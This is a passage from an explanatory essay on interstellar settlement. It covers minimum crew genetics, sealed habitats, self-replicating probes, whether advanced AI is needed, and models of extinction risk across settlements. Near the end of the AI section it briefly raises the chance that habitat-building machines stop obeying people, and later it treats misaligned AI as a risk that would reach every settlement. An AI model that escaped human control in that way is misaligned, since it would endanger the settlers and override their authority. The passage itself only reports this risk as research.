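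The rules about children mattered more than the number of people. When each woman could have two children on average, whatever the state of the ship, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Two children each are not quite enough to replace a population in which some people are infertile or die young. Marin and Beluffi then let the rule vary. Women could have three children on average while the ship had room, and couples had to stop when it was 90% full. With births allowed between the ages of 32 and 40 and no children between relatives, the results were:

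| People at departure | Simulated voyages that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 28 | None |
| 50 | About half |
| 68 | 94% to 98% |
| 98 | All |

A hundred successes in a hundred simulations are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The disaster also comes late, when the population has grown to several hundred and can recover. A crew of 98 might not survive the same disaster in the first century. Marin and Beluffi call their figure a lower limit because the program leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants in small populations).

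The anthropologist Cameron Smith arrived at the highest figures in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). For a voyage of about 150 years he recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, with 40,000 as a safe choice, of whom 23,400 would be of reproductive age. It may seem odd that a much shorter trip needs hundreds of times as many people, but inbreeding is only part of what Smith was guarding against. A standard formula gives the share of genetic diversity that a population keeps after g generations:

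(1 − 1/(2N))^g

where N is the effective number of people who breed. If N is 100, the population keeps 98% of its diversity after the five generations of Smith's voyage and 93% after the 14 generations of a 423-year one. After 210 generations, or about 6,300 years, it would keep only 35%. On a short voyage, even a small group avoids most of the loss, although rare gene variants disappear sooner than this average suggests.

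Smith wanted a margin for at least one severe catastrophe and about 10,000 healthy breeding adults at the end of the voyage. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he points out that natural populations of vertebrates rarely fall below 5,000 to 7,000. Below that size, deaths may leave too few suitable mates, so births decline and the group shrinks further. A ship's crew could not leave a disaster area or marry into another group, as people on Earth can.

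The anthropologist John Moore had earlier estimated that a 200-year voyage would need 150 to 180 people. He drew on small bands of hunter-gatherers that have lasted for millennia, but such bands find partners in neighbouring bands, so they were never as isolated as a starship's crew would be. The estimates differ mostly because Marin and Beluffi looked for the fewest people who could survive under strict rules, while Smith looked for a number that would leave a comfortable reserve.

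Smith and Marin later worked with Hein on the review, in which they recommend self-supporting villages of about 1,000 people, with as many villages in a ship as its builders can afford. Early farming villages around the world averaged about that size. Separate villages could isolate an epidemic and still exchange marriage partners. Nobody knows how many people it would take to preserve all the skills the ship depends on, and that number could be larger than the number needed to keep the population genetically healthy.

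### Closed habitats

The crew could not live on stored food. *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* (2019) recommends farming on board, partly because it would prevent vitamin deficiency, renew the air and recycle waste. Dried food for 1,000 people, at 0.6 kilograms each per day, would also be too heavy to carry, at more than 90,000 tonnes for 423 years. The same research group calculated that 500 people could feed themselves from 0.45 square kilometres of artificial land.

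Biosphere 2, a glass complex of about 1.3 hectares in Arizona, was the best-known attempt to run a sealed ecosystem with people inside. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew around 80% of their food and were often hungry. Over 16 months, oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14.5%, equivalent to the oxygen available high in the mountains, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and bare concrete hid the problem by absorbing the carbon dioxide they produced. Most of the vertebrate species and the pollinating insects died out, and the crew split into two hostile factions. A second crew entered in 1994, but the mission ended after six months amid a dispute over the project's management.

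Smaller and simpler systems have worked better. In the early 1970s three people spent 180 days in BIOS-3, a sealed complex in Siberia that recycled nearly all its air and water, though they ate some food from outside. In 2017 and 2018 eight Chinese volunteers took turns living in groups of four in Lunar Palace 1, a laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days. The longest single stay was 200 days, and the team reported recycling about 98% of the materials.

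A ship might manage with 98% recycling. If 1,000 people each used five kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, and 2% of it came from stores, the stores for 423 years would weigh about 15,000 tonnes. That is a lot for a 100,000-tonne ship, but not impossible. Slow changes are a bigger worry. Biosphere 2's oxygen problem took months to become serious, and a 370-day trial might not reveal a nutrient shortage or plant disease that takes decades to develop. The people in all these habitats also had electricity and expert help from outside, and they could leave.

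### Children in space

No mammal is known to have been conceived, carried to term and born in space. In 1979 Soviet scientists put male and female rats together on the satellite Cosmos 1129, but none of the females gave birth. On a space shuttle flight in 1998, about half of the youngest rats on board died, apparently because they had trouble nursing in weightlessness.

Experiments on separate stages of reproduction have gone better. Japanese researchers stored freeze-dried mouse sperm on the International Space Station for almost six years, then used it to produce healthy pups on Earth. In 2021 astronauts thawed mouse embryos on the station and grew them for four days, to about the stage at which they would attach to the womb.

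A rotating ship could avoid weightlessness. A ship turning twice a minute would need its living quarters about 220 metres from the centre to match Earth's gravity. No crew has lived in a spacecraft that produced anything close to that gravity. Radiation may be harder to deal with. Earth's magnetic field partly protects the space station, so experiments there provide little evidence about pregnancy between the stars, where a crew would depend on thick shielding for generations.

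### Machines that last

The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, are the best evidence that complex machines can survive a long time in deep space. Both were still working 48 years later. A 423-year voyage would last almost nine times as long, and a starship would have far more parts that could fail.

The Voyager probes lasted partly because engineers on Earth kept finding ways around faults. In late 2023 a failed memory chip made Voyager 1's data unreadable, and engineers took five months to begin restoring the data by moving software to other parts of the memory. They have also had to switch off instruments as the probes' nuclear power supplies weaken by about four watts a year. A starship's crew could replace broken parts, which nobody can do on Voyager, but they would be too far from Earth to get advice in time.

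Hein and colleagues recommend testing a world ship's systems in the solar system for as long as the voyage would last. Such a test would take centuries, but permanent habitats orbiting the Sun could serve as one.

### Frozen embryos and hibernation

Carrying frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could greatly reduce the number of people on board. A small crew would then have little reason to fear inbreeding, though it would still be vulnerable to accidents. Smith set this option aside because it is so far from how human communities have always lived, but that doesn't show it would fail. In 2025 a healthy boy was born from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years. Over 400 years, radiation would slowly damage frozen cells, which cannot repair themselves, but a small freezer is much easier to shield than living quarters for a whole community.

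Hein and colleagues rank a ship carrying embryos and no adults as the most mature of five ways to move people between stars, ahead even of the world ship. That ranking seems generous. In 2017, researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but nobody has grown a mammal from embryo to birth outside a womb. Machines would also have to raise the children, which might well require advanced AI.

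Hibernation would let adults make the trip with less food and living space. Doctors can cool patients for hours or days, but no human has hibernated. Hein and colleagues put the longest true suspension of life at less than an hour. Bears hibernate for months but still age. Even if hibernation slowed ageing tenfold, the crew would be 42 years older on arrival, so at this speed their ageing would have to come much closer to a complete stop.

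### Problems of scale and unsolved problems

Energy, fuel and ship size are problems of scale. Engineers know what they would need, and a much richer civilisation could pay for it. Crew size is also a problem of scale, because a larger ship can carry more people. Fusion propulsion is partly one, since laboratories have ignited single fuel pellets, but an engine that does this hundreds of times a second for years would be a new kind of machine.

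Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited energy. Nobody knows how to keep a small ecosystem healthy for centuries without outside help, or how a few thousand people could make every part their ship might need. Researchers also don't know whether people can have healthy children in interstellar space, or whether a small society could stay peaceful and competent for 14 generations. Suspended animation and artificial wombs would avoid some of these difficulties, but both depend on biology that is not yet understood.

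Of these problems, only raising children without adults clearly requires advanced AI. Maintenance comes closest among the others, but ordinary automation might be enough. The case for a human route without advanced AI therefore depends heavily on having enough time, since it would probably take several centuries to build the economy, test the habitats and make the crossing. The Sun's ageing leaves far more time than that, but on the experts' estimates of human-made risk, civilisation may not survive that long.

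## Design studies for settlement by machines, and whether advanced AI is needed

Most of a crewed starship's mass is there to keep people alive for centuries. A machine needs no farm, air or living space, and its ship could be far smaller if the machine could build what it needed after landing. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials at its destination. A machine that can do this can also build power stations, factories and homes.

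In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. It seems to need a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. He avoided this by using the instructions twice. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the process as

I + A + B → I + A + B

where I is a set of instructions for making machines A and B. Machine B reads the instructions and builds a new A and B. Machine A copies the instructions without interpreting them, so they never have to describe themselves. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. This shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but von Neumann's machine drew on a stockroom of ready-made parts, and a probe would find only rock, ice and gas.

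People often call these spacecraft von Neumann probes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever applied the idea to interstellar travel. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with first proposing it in a scientific publication, in 1974.

### From arrival to the first copy

The first detailed engineering estimate came from Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. He adapted Project Daedalus, the fusion-powered flyby probe, so that it could stop at Barnard's Star and reproduce. With fuel, the new ship would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times as much as Daedalus, mainly because it would have to accelerate all the fuel it later used for braking. It would work as follows:

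1. After a journey of about 50 years, the ship goes into orbit around a small moon of a planet like Jupiter.
2. A 443-tonne package of robots, the "seed", lands on the moon with a 412-megawatt power supply from the ship. The robots mine and refine ore, and use it to make more robots.
3. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. Floating plants in the planet's atmosphere collect deuterium and helium-3 for fuel.
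4. The factory spends another 500 years building one new ship and filling it with 10.1 million tonnes of fuel.

The seed grows exponentially:

M(t) = 443 tonnes × e^(0.0133t)

where t is the time in years. Its mass doubles about every 52 years, so after 500 years it is 780 times as large. If the original robots tried to build a ship directly, they would need 390,000 years. If they kept multiplying for 1,000 years instead of 500, they could then build three ships every two years.

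Freitas calculated how much of each of 84 chemical elements a ship would contain and compared this with the composition of asteroids. The factory would have to process almost four tonnes of ore per second, about two-thirds of it to obtain enough molybdenum. He assumed that refineries would become ten times better than those of the 1970s, and that a one-tonne "semi-intelligent" robot could match the output of a human factory worker, 50 tonnes per year. At that rate, 22 robots could make all the ship's ordinary parts, while other robots would mine, refine and assemble. But the human workers who achieved that output also relied on tools and supplies from an entire economy.

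Electronics were the hardest part to copy. Human workers made microchips so slowly that the robots needed to replace those workers would have weighed more than the whole seed. Freitas proposed letting general-purpose robots multiply for 267 years and then converting them into chip makers.

The seed's computers would have to find ore, schedule production, organise repairs and respond to emergencies. Freitas allowed 54 tonnes for six copies of the instructions, each about 1.1 terabytes, which would now fit on a few memory cards. He said much less about the software, and Hein and Baxter point out that he gave no details of the AI.

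*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a NASA summer study that included a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

Self-reproducing probes make most sense for exploring a large part of the galaxy. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found them better than ordinary probes for searches of more than 1,000 stars. But outliving the Sun might take only one successful settlement. A machine that could build an industry but not another starship would be enough, and it would not have to collect ten million tonnes of fuel.

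### A 30-gram replicator and six hours of sunlight

The most ambitious scheme comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could start settling every galaxy within reach. Their plan rests on two assumptions about technology over the next few thousand years:

- People will be able to do, under their own control, anything that already happens in nature. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, this includes self-replicating machines and AI.
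- People will be able to automate any task that anyone can perform, including building new machines and factories.

They took Freitas's design, rounded to 500 tonnes, as an upper limit on the mass of a replicator, and gave its copying time as 500 years, which leaves out the 500 years needed to grow the factory. For their main case they chose a 30-gram replicator, including the AI and robot arms, because an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

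A launcher in the solar system would accelerate the probes, so they would carry fuel only for braking. The table shows how long the launches would take if they used all the energy that collectors around the Sun could supply.

| Braking engine | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Time to launch all probes | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
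| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours come from the fusion case. At 80% of light speed, 762 million galaxies are within reach. With two probes for each, in case one hits dust, that makes 1.52 billion probes. Each would carry 9 × 10^20 joules, about a year and a half of world energy supply, and all of them together would carry 1.37 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If the collectors turn a third of this into useful power and the launcher passes on half of that, the launches take

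1.37 × 10^30 ÷ (3.8 × 10^26 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 21,600 seconds

which is six hours. Several of the numbers behind this result are assumptions.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the replicator | 30 grams | Assumed, by comparison with seeds and bacteria |
| Replicator's ability to build an industry alone | Complete | Assumed |
| Fusion engine | Nearly perfect, and able to consume its own structure as fuel | Assumed |
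| Launch mass | 13.6 tonnes, rounded up to 15 | Calculated from the rocket equation |
| Galaxies within reach | 762 million | Calculated from the expansion of the universe |
| Efficiency of collectors and launcher | One-third and one-half | Assumed |
| Time to build the collectors | 31 years | Calculated, assuming that automatic mines can take Mercury apart |
| Time to launch | 6 hours | Calculated from the figures above |

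The mass of the replicator matters most, since a 500-tonne one raises the estimate from six hours to 11,400 years. An acorn is also an optimistic model for a replicator, because it grows in soil that already contains water and microbes, while a probe would land on bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that extracting materials would be harder for the probe, but expect lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry to help.

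They consider the engines and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the plan. At 80% of light speed, the mass of the probe and its fuel depends extremely heavily on the engine. With the exhaust speed planned for Daedalus, the 15-tonne probe would weigh almost nine billion tonnes with its fuel.

A trip to the nearest star is far less demanding. Suppose a launcher accelerated a spacecraft carrying a 500-tonne replicator to 1% of light speed, and the spacecraft braked with a Daedalus-type engine. The spacecraft would weigh about 680 tonnes at launch, and its kinetic energy would be about 3 × 10^18 joules, less than two days of world energy supply. At 10% of light speed, it would weigh about 10,500 tonnes, and its kinetic energy would equal nearly eight years of supply. Both trips would require a working replicator, but not taking a planet apart.

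### The parts a machine cannot yet copy

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with technology that exists or soon will. Their 70-kilogram probe would visit asteroids and scoop up metal dust with a robotic arm. It would mix the dust with a carbon-based binder, print parts from the mixture and heat them until the metal fused. This process could produce about 70% of the probe's mass, mostly frames, brackets and other mechanical parts. Chips, sensors, lasers and solar cells would come from Earth.

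A probe that could make 70% of itself would save little launch mass per copy. Each copy would still need about 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, while an ordinary probe with no mining or printing equipment would weigh only about 25 kilograms. Replication would reduce the total launch mass only after about 17 copies, or four if the probe could make 90% of itself. Borgue and Hein thought a partially self-replicating probe could launch within ten years, and after six years none has.

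At another star, even a small share of imported parts would be a serious problem. If Freitas's factory needed 1% of its mass from Earth, the imports would weigh about 3,460 tonnes, almost eight times as much as the seed meant to grow into it. The probe would have to make nearly everything itself, and it would need to either build the machines that make chips or do without modern chips.

Simpler electronics might make self-replication easier. Engineers have identified a way to 3D-print neural-network circuits from the kinds of material found on asteroids, and some of them think complete self-replicating machines are close. These printed circuits are much bulkier and slower than ordinary chips, so they suit a mining robot better than an advanced AI. A probe might carry a large stock of good chips for its main computer and print cruder circuits for its robots. Advanced AI could help solve many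 of the other manufacturing problems, but it would need good chips, which are the hardest component to make.

### What the AI on board would have to do

Hein and Baxter divide interstellar probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science mission that people planned in advance. A Philosopher devises its own research and might copy itself. A Founder, the type needed for settlement, builds habitats or alters a planet so that people can live there. An Ambassador deals with any aliens.

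To compare the abilities these probes need, they use a measure of general intelligence:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(g, μ)

V is how well the AI is expected to achieve goal g in environment μ, on a scale from zero to one. The sum covers all environments and goals, with the weights ν and γ reflecting how much each counts. Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer trained on the solar system would score close to zero in very different surroundings. This was a fair description of most AI in 2018, but recent general-purpose models handle unfamiliar tasks much better, though not always reliably.

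The measure also allows success on one goal to offset failure on another. An AI that scores 0.2 on each of two equally weighted goals gets the same total as one that scores 0.4 on the first and nothing on the second. A Founder could not offset failures this way, because a habitat with excellent air but no water would kill everyone in it.

Hein and Baxter conclude that narrow but highly capable AI could in principle handle most probe missions, without human-level general AI. The likely exception is Founders, the probes that would establish colonies. A colony is so complex that it will produce problems nobody foresaw, so Hein and Baxter expect the AI to need a broad range of abilities at or above the human level. Materials would also bring surprises, because producing pure metals requires processes designed for a particular ore. Heating crushed rock until it sticks together works almost anywhere,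 but it makes weak parts.

Hein and Baxter estimate that a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes in the 2050s, including 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators to get rid of heat. This assumes the computer uses around 100 megawatts, whereas a brain uses about 25 watts, and AI may not need to imitate a brain. Some large AI models already run on a single rack of computers that draws roughly 100 kilowatts. At the same ratio of weight to power, the solar cells and radiators for such a rack would together weigh 200 kilograms. These models are not yet advanced AI, but their power use suggests that 260 tonnes is too high.

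The 30-gram replicator looks too light to run a human-level AI, since the human brain, the only known natural example of human-level intelligence, weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg could reply that the AI might travel as stored data, which needs only a few grams, and start running once the replicator had built a bigger computer. But the replicator would then have to begin its work without the AI.

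### Autonomy in 2026

Ordinary software has navigated and landed spacecraft without help since 2020, when Borgue and Hein thought AI was too immature for these tasks and that they would require something like general AI. In October 2020 NASA's OSIRIS-REx guided itself to a chosen spot on the asteroid Bennu by matching camera images to a stored map. Four months later the Perseverance rover used a similar method to avoid dangerous ground as it landed on Mars. DART steered itself for the last four hours before it hit the asteroid Dimorphos.

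In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove routes on Mars that a general-purpose AI model had planned. But the model ran on Earth, and engineers checked its plans in a simulation before sending them to the rover. Most spacecraft still switch to a safe mode and wait for instructions when something unexpected happens.

AI has advanced even faster outside space missions. By late 2026 AI agents can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The objection that AI lacks the reasoning ability for self-replicating probes is therefore much weaker than it was in 2020. There is still little evidence that AI can keep a whole industry running for centuries. Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots help build other robots, has run parts of its factory without workers for up to 30 days at a time, but it gets its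 materials and many of its parts from outside.

By the survival formula, an unsupervised probe would have a 90% chance of getting through the 1,000 years between landing and the first copy only if its chance of a fatal mistake stayed below about 1 in 9,500 per year. A controller that made one fatal mistake in every thousand days of work would last less than three years on average. Backup computers could catch many mistakes before they became fatal, but they would help less if they all ran the same faulty software.

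### Stross's industrial-base objection

In his 2014 review of whether people could settle other stars, Beckstead listed six steps, from deciding to go to building a civilisation on arrival. He thought the last step was the most uncertain. He found no book or scientific paper arguing that interstellar settlement was impossible, though he spent only 36 hours on the project and relied heavily on interviews.

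The most sceptical person Beckstead interviewed was the science-fiction writer Charles Stross. According to Beckstead's notes, Stross thought that industrial civilisation probably depends on at least a billion people, including those in schools, science, manufacturing and all their supporting services. He found it extremely hard to see how a colony could replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people. A ship for that many people would be the size of a small nation. At 100 tonnes per person, 300,000 settlers would need a ship of 30 million tonnes, and accelerating it to 1% of light speed would take more than 200 years of today's world energy supply.

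Stross's numbers are rough judgements. A colony could do without most consumer goods, and Earth could send it designs and advice by radio, but it would still need medicines, pumps, electronics and the tools to make them. Freitas's 22 robots probably leave out too much of the economy that supports each worker, while Stross's figure of a billion people covers much that a colony could live without. Nobody has worked out the smallest industry that can maintain itself. If it takes hundreds of thousands of people, the ships that designers have proposed for a few thousand could keep a crew alive on the way, but the colony could still fail after arrival.

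Advanced AI would directly address the objection, because machines could do the work of the missing people. Beckstead's review describes Stross as believing that people are likely to colonise the stars if they develop advanced AI and robotics. In the interview notes, Stross is more cautious. He called settlement "feasible" in that case and saw no insurmountable obstacle, but he doubted that an investment with such a distant return would attract funding, and thought it unsettled whether advanced AI was possible even in principle.

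Beckstead expected that machines able to do essentially all human tasks could build a civilisation even in a very hostile place. He called this an intuition and said that people with different background assumptions might well disagree. He added that AI would also reduce many of the other obstacles, since robots don't suffer from weightlessness, inbreeding or old age.

### Whether settlement depends on advanced AI

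People who say settlement "needs AI" might mean that advanced AI is strictly necessary, or that it is necessary in practice because every other route is too slow or expensive. A weaker claim is that advanced AI would only make settlement cheaper and sooner. Others argue that narrow automation, meaning machines that each do a limited range of tasks, is enough.

Interstellar settlement almost certainly does not strictly require advanced AI. People already run an industrial civilisation without it, so a large enough group could in principle run one elsewhere, and no known law of physics prevents a ship from carrying them. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples and a factory would count as a self-replicating probe, though not a practical one. Sandberg told Beckstead that he thought settlement was possible even if general AI is impossible.

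A bacterium copies itself without any intelligence, so copying alone does not require advanced AI. Engineers could do the difficult thinking before launch and use narrow automation to carry out a fixed plan. But bacteria succeed in conditions to which evolution has adapted them, and a probe would arrive somewhere nobody had visited. Ordinary probes could reduce the uncertainty by surveying the site first.

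A probe at a nearby star could also get help from Earth. Hein and Baxter rule out waiting for instructions, and they are right about emergencies and fast flybys, but a factory that takes 500 years to grow has more time. An exchange of messages with Proxima Centauri takes about eight and a half years, so in 500 years engineers on Earth could answer almost 60 questions in a row, and any number at once. If the factory had to solve 1,000 problems one after another, waiting for answers would add 8,500 years. That is short compared with the Sun's remaining life, but the machines would have to survive the wait, and people on Earth would have to keep answering. A small human crew would complement narrow machines much better than engineers on Earth, because it could make decisions immediately.

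The claim that advanced AI only makes settlement cheaper and sooner holds for the journey, but understates what AI might do after arrival. A 500-tonne machine has one two-hundredth of the mass of the 100,000-tonne crewed ship, and needs proportionally less energy to reach the same speed. Once there, if Stross is right about the size of the industrial base a settlement would need, advanced AI would replace a population that might otherwise be too large to send.

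Whether advanced AI is necessary in practice depends on how small a workable industry can be and how long civilisation has to build the alternatives. If people went without advanced AI for 500 years and faced Ord's human-made hazards other than AI at a constant 9% per century, they would have about a 62% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over that period. The delay would be dangerous, but it would not make settlement without advanced AI hopeless. Nobody has shown that a human route with good ordinary automation would work, though the evidence does not show that it must fail.

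Advanced AI will probably arrive before anyone can test whether settlement needs it. Hein and Baxter expected general AI and the first interstellar probes at about the same time, around the middle of this century. Since then, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, while the best-funded starship project is on hold. Companies are developing AI for reasons that have little to do with interstellar settlement, so most of its risk would exist even if nobody planned to leave the solar system. Settlement adds to that risk only to the extent that it leads people to build advanced AI sooner or give it more independence than they otherwise would.

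### Preparing a place for people or replacing them

Machines could prepare another star system for people. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) describes plans in which AI probes build colonies on planets or in space before the settlers arrive. People could stay at home until the machines reported that the air, water and farms had worked for several decades. If the probe travelled at 10% of light speed, construction took 500 years and the crewed ship travelled at 1% of light speed, the first settlers would reach Proxima Centauri nearly 1,000 years after the probe left. They would still have to keep their ship working for four centuries, but they would not have to bring an entire industry with them.

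Machines could also raise the first generation, from frozen embryos or from DNA they built using data radioed from Earth. Some designers have suggested robot parents with good language skills, which Hein and Baxter think may be optimistic. Children need more than language and physical care, and they normally get many of the microbes their bodies depend on from other people. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that a group of children raised without adults would develop abnormally and die out. Whoever programmed the machines would decide which values and beliefs the children learned, and the children would have no one else to consult.

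Other plans send no biological people. The settlers could be AI systems, or detailed copies of human minds run on machines, if scientists ever learn how to make them. Neither kind of settler would need breathable air or a habitable planet. Storing the copies would not be the obstacle, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one gram of diamond could in theory hold the connections of as many brains as there are people in Britain.

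Advanced AI is optional if machines prepare a habitat for adult settlers, probably necessary if they raise children, and necessary by definition if AI takes humanity's place. Machines that build a habitat and then hand it over must also still obey people when the settlers arrive centuries later. Hein and Baxter treat ensuring this as an open problem for any AI that can rewrite its own goals. News of a failure at Proxima Centauri would take more than four years to reach Earth.

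## Probability models of survival across many settlements

A settlement around another star protects humanity only if it can survive whatever destroys Earth. If disasters stay where they start, each new settlement makes extinction much less likely. If some disasters reach every settlement, adding more reduces the risk only up to a point. If any settlement can start such a disaster, a civilisation may become less safe as it spreads.

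### Settlements that fail independently

Let r be the probability that a disaster destroys a given settlement in a century, and suppose that the fate of one has no effect on the others. The probability that all n settlements fail in the same century is

r^n

If r is 10%, the risk of extinction is 1% per century with two settlements and one in 100,000 with five.

Toby Ord argues, in a comment on Jordan Stone's online essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), that a civilisation in this model needs surprisingly few settlements to last indefinitely. The number only has to grow logarithmically, which means adding the same number of settlements each time the civilisation becomes ten times older. Suppose it has two settlements in its tenth century, four in its hundredth and six in its thousandth. If r is 10%, the risks of extinction in those centuries are 1%, 0.01%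 and 0.0001%. The risks over all future centuries then add up to a finite total, and from the tenth century onwards the civilisation has about a 90% chance of never dying out.

These figures assume that survivors resettle every lost site within the century. With resettlement, a civilisation of five settlements has a 99.9% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Without it, the chance that even one of the five lasts that long is about 0.013%.

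Resettlement voyages between stars would last four centuries or more, so periods of 500 years are more realistic than single centuries. A settlement with a 10% risk per century has a 41% chance of failing within 500 years, and the chance that all five fail in the same period is about 1.2%. This is equivalent to 0.23% per century, 230 times the 0.001% calculated with single centuries.

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that a civilisation can nevertheless outlast local extinctions if its settlements launch successful colony ships more often than they die out. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars could repopulate Earth after a war or an asteroid strike. Settlements at nearby stars would survive a war between planets or a disaster involving the Sun, and a civilisation spread across much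 of the galaxy would survive supernovae and gamma-ray bursts.

In the standard mathematical model of random births and deaths, if settlements found new ones twice as often as they die, a civilisation that starts with one settlement has a 50% chance of eventual extinction, and one that starts with five has a 3% chance. If settlements die at least as often as they found new ones, extinction is certain. A settlement with a 10% risk of dying each century lasts about 950 years on average, so it would have to found new ones more often than once every 950 years. Wright and colleagues deliberately assumed a slow pace of one ship every 10,000 years. That would be enough only if the risk to each settlement were below about 1% per century.

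Some disasters kill part of a population and leave the rest to recover. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) compares one large colony with several smaller ones when each person has the same chance of surviving a catastrophe. The divided population suffers catastrophes more often because each colony has its own, and its small colonies are easier to wipe out. It can still survive under harsher conditions than the single colony, because having several chances to survive outweighs both disadvantages.

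The assumption that settlements fail independently is easiest to defend for economic and social collapse. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) argues that a failing society could send too few refugees to bring down its neighbours. In his example, a ship like Daedalus carries 200 people and its fuel takes 20 years to collect, so four neighbouring systems would each receive 50 newcomers every 20 years. Seizing a neighbour's resources makes even less sense, since the materials people need weigh far more than the people. A collapsing society might also lose the ability to build ships. Wiley compares this to Easter Island, whose people, in the account he follows, cut down the trees they needed for ocean-going canoes.

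He sets aside destructive ideas, which can travel by radio. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) suggests that long travel and communication times would leave settlements culturally isolated and less willing to invest in expansion. Distance protects a settlement from a neighbour's collapse, but it also makes others less likely to come and replace that neighbour.

### Disasters that reach every settlement

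Now add a common-cause risk, with probability c per century. The total becomes

c + (1 − c) × r^n

With r at 10% and c at 1%, the results are:

| Settlements | Risk of extinction per century | Time until the chance of extinction reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 600 years |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 1.0% | 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 6,900 years |

The second settlement removes most of the risk, and settlements after the third remove almost none. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the civilisation would have to reduce c, the risk common to all settlements, to about 1 in 14,000 per century.

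Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* allow a rough calculation for known dangers. Suppose misaligned AI, at 10% per century, would destroy every settlement, and his other human-made hazards, at about 9%, would destroy only one. The total risk per century would be 18% with one settlement and 10.7% with two, and it would never fall below 10%, however many settlements there were.

That calculation repeats the AI risk every century. If most of the danger lies in the first construction of advanced AI, whether humanity survives it will probably be decided before anyone reaches another star. Later settlements would then face a lower common-cause risk, but settlement would not have caused the reduction.

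### When any settlement can destroy the rest

A larger civilisation also has more places where someone could start a disaster that kills everyone. Let q be the probability per century that a given settlement does so, by accident or on purpose. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.01%, one settlement is very safe and many are not.

| Settlements | Chance per century that one destroys all |
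|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to people on a single planet. If E people or groups each have a means of ending civilisation, and each uses it with probability P per year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate E for biotechnology, he searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 authors who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If each had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending organism, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 390 years.

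The number of authors is a very rough guide, since publishing papers on genetics is far from being able to make and spread such an organism, and no one has shown that one is possible. Sotos also recommends modelling each planet separately, because one attack need not kill people on all of them. Modelled this way, having many capable people raises r, the risk to each settlement, to about 16% per century in this example, but spreading out would still help.

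Ord combines the two effects in a comment. He supposes that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and that survivors can restore any planet that fails.

| Planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
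| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Negligible | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Negligible | 63% | 63% |

The safest number of planets is six. With about 105,000, the civilisation faces the same risk as it did with one. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but the safest number depends surprisingly little on how dangerous each planet is to the rest. If each planet's chance of destroying them all were one in a billion, the safest number would rise only to nine.

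Ord doubts that a larger population raises the risk in the same way as more settlements, because a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens, but there may be no way to restrain the most reckless systems in a galaxy. If so, n should count independent governments. With a hundred billion of them, keeping the total risk below 1% per century would require each to have less than a one-in-ten-trillion chance per century of destroying the rest. Ord suggests avoiding this requirement by making most settlements incapable of such harm. They might contain only robots, or people living with simple technology or in virtual worlds that give them no way to affect anything outside.

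### Which threats can cross between stars

| Threat | Could it spread between planets? | Could it spread between stars? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or supervolcano | No | No | Independent failures |
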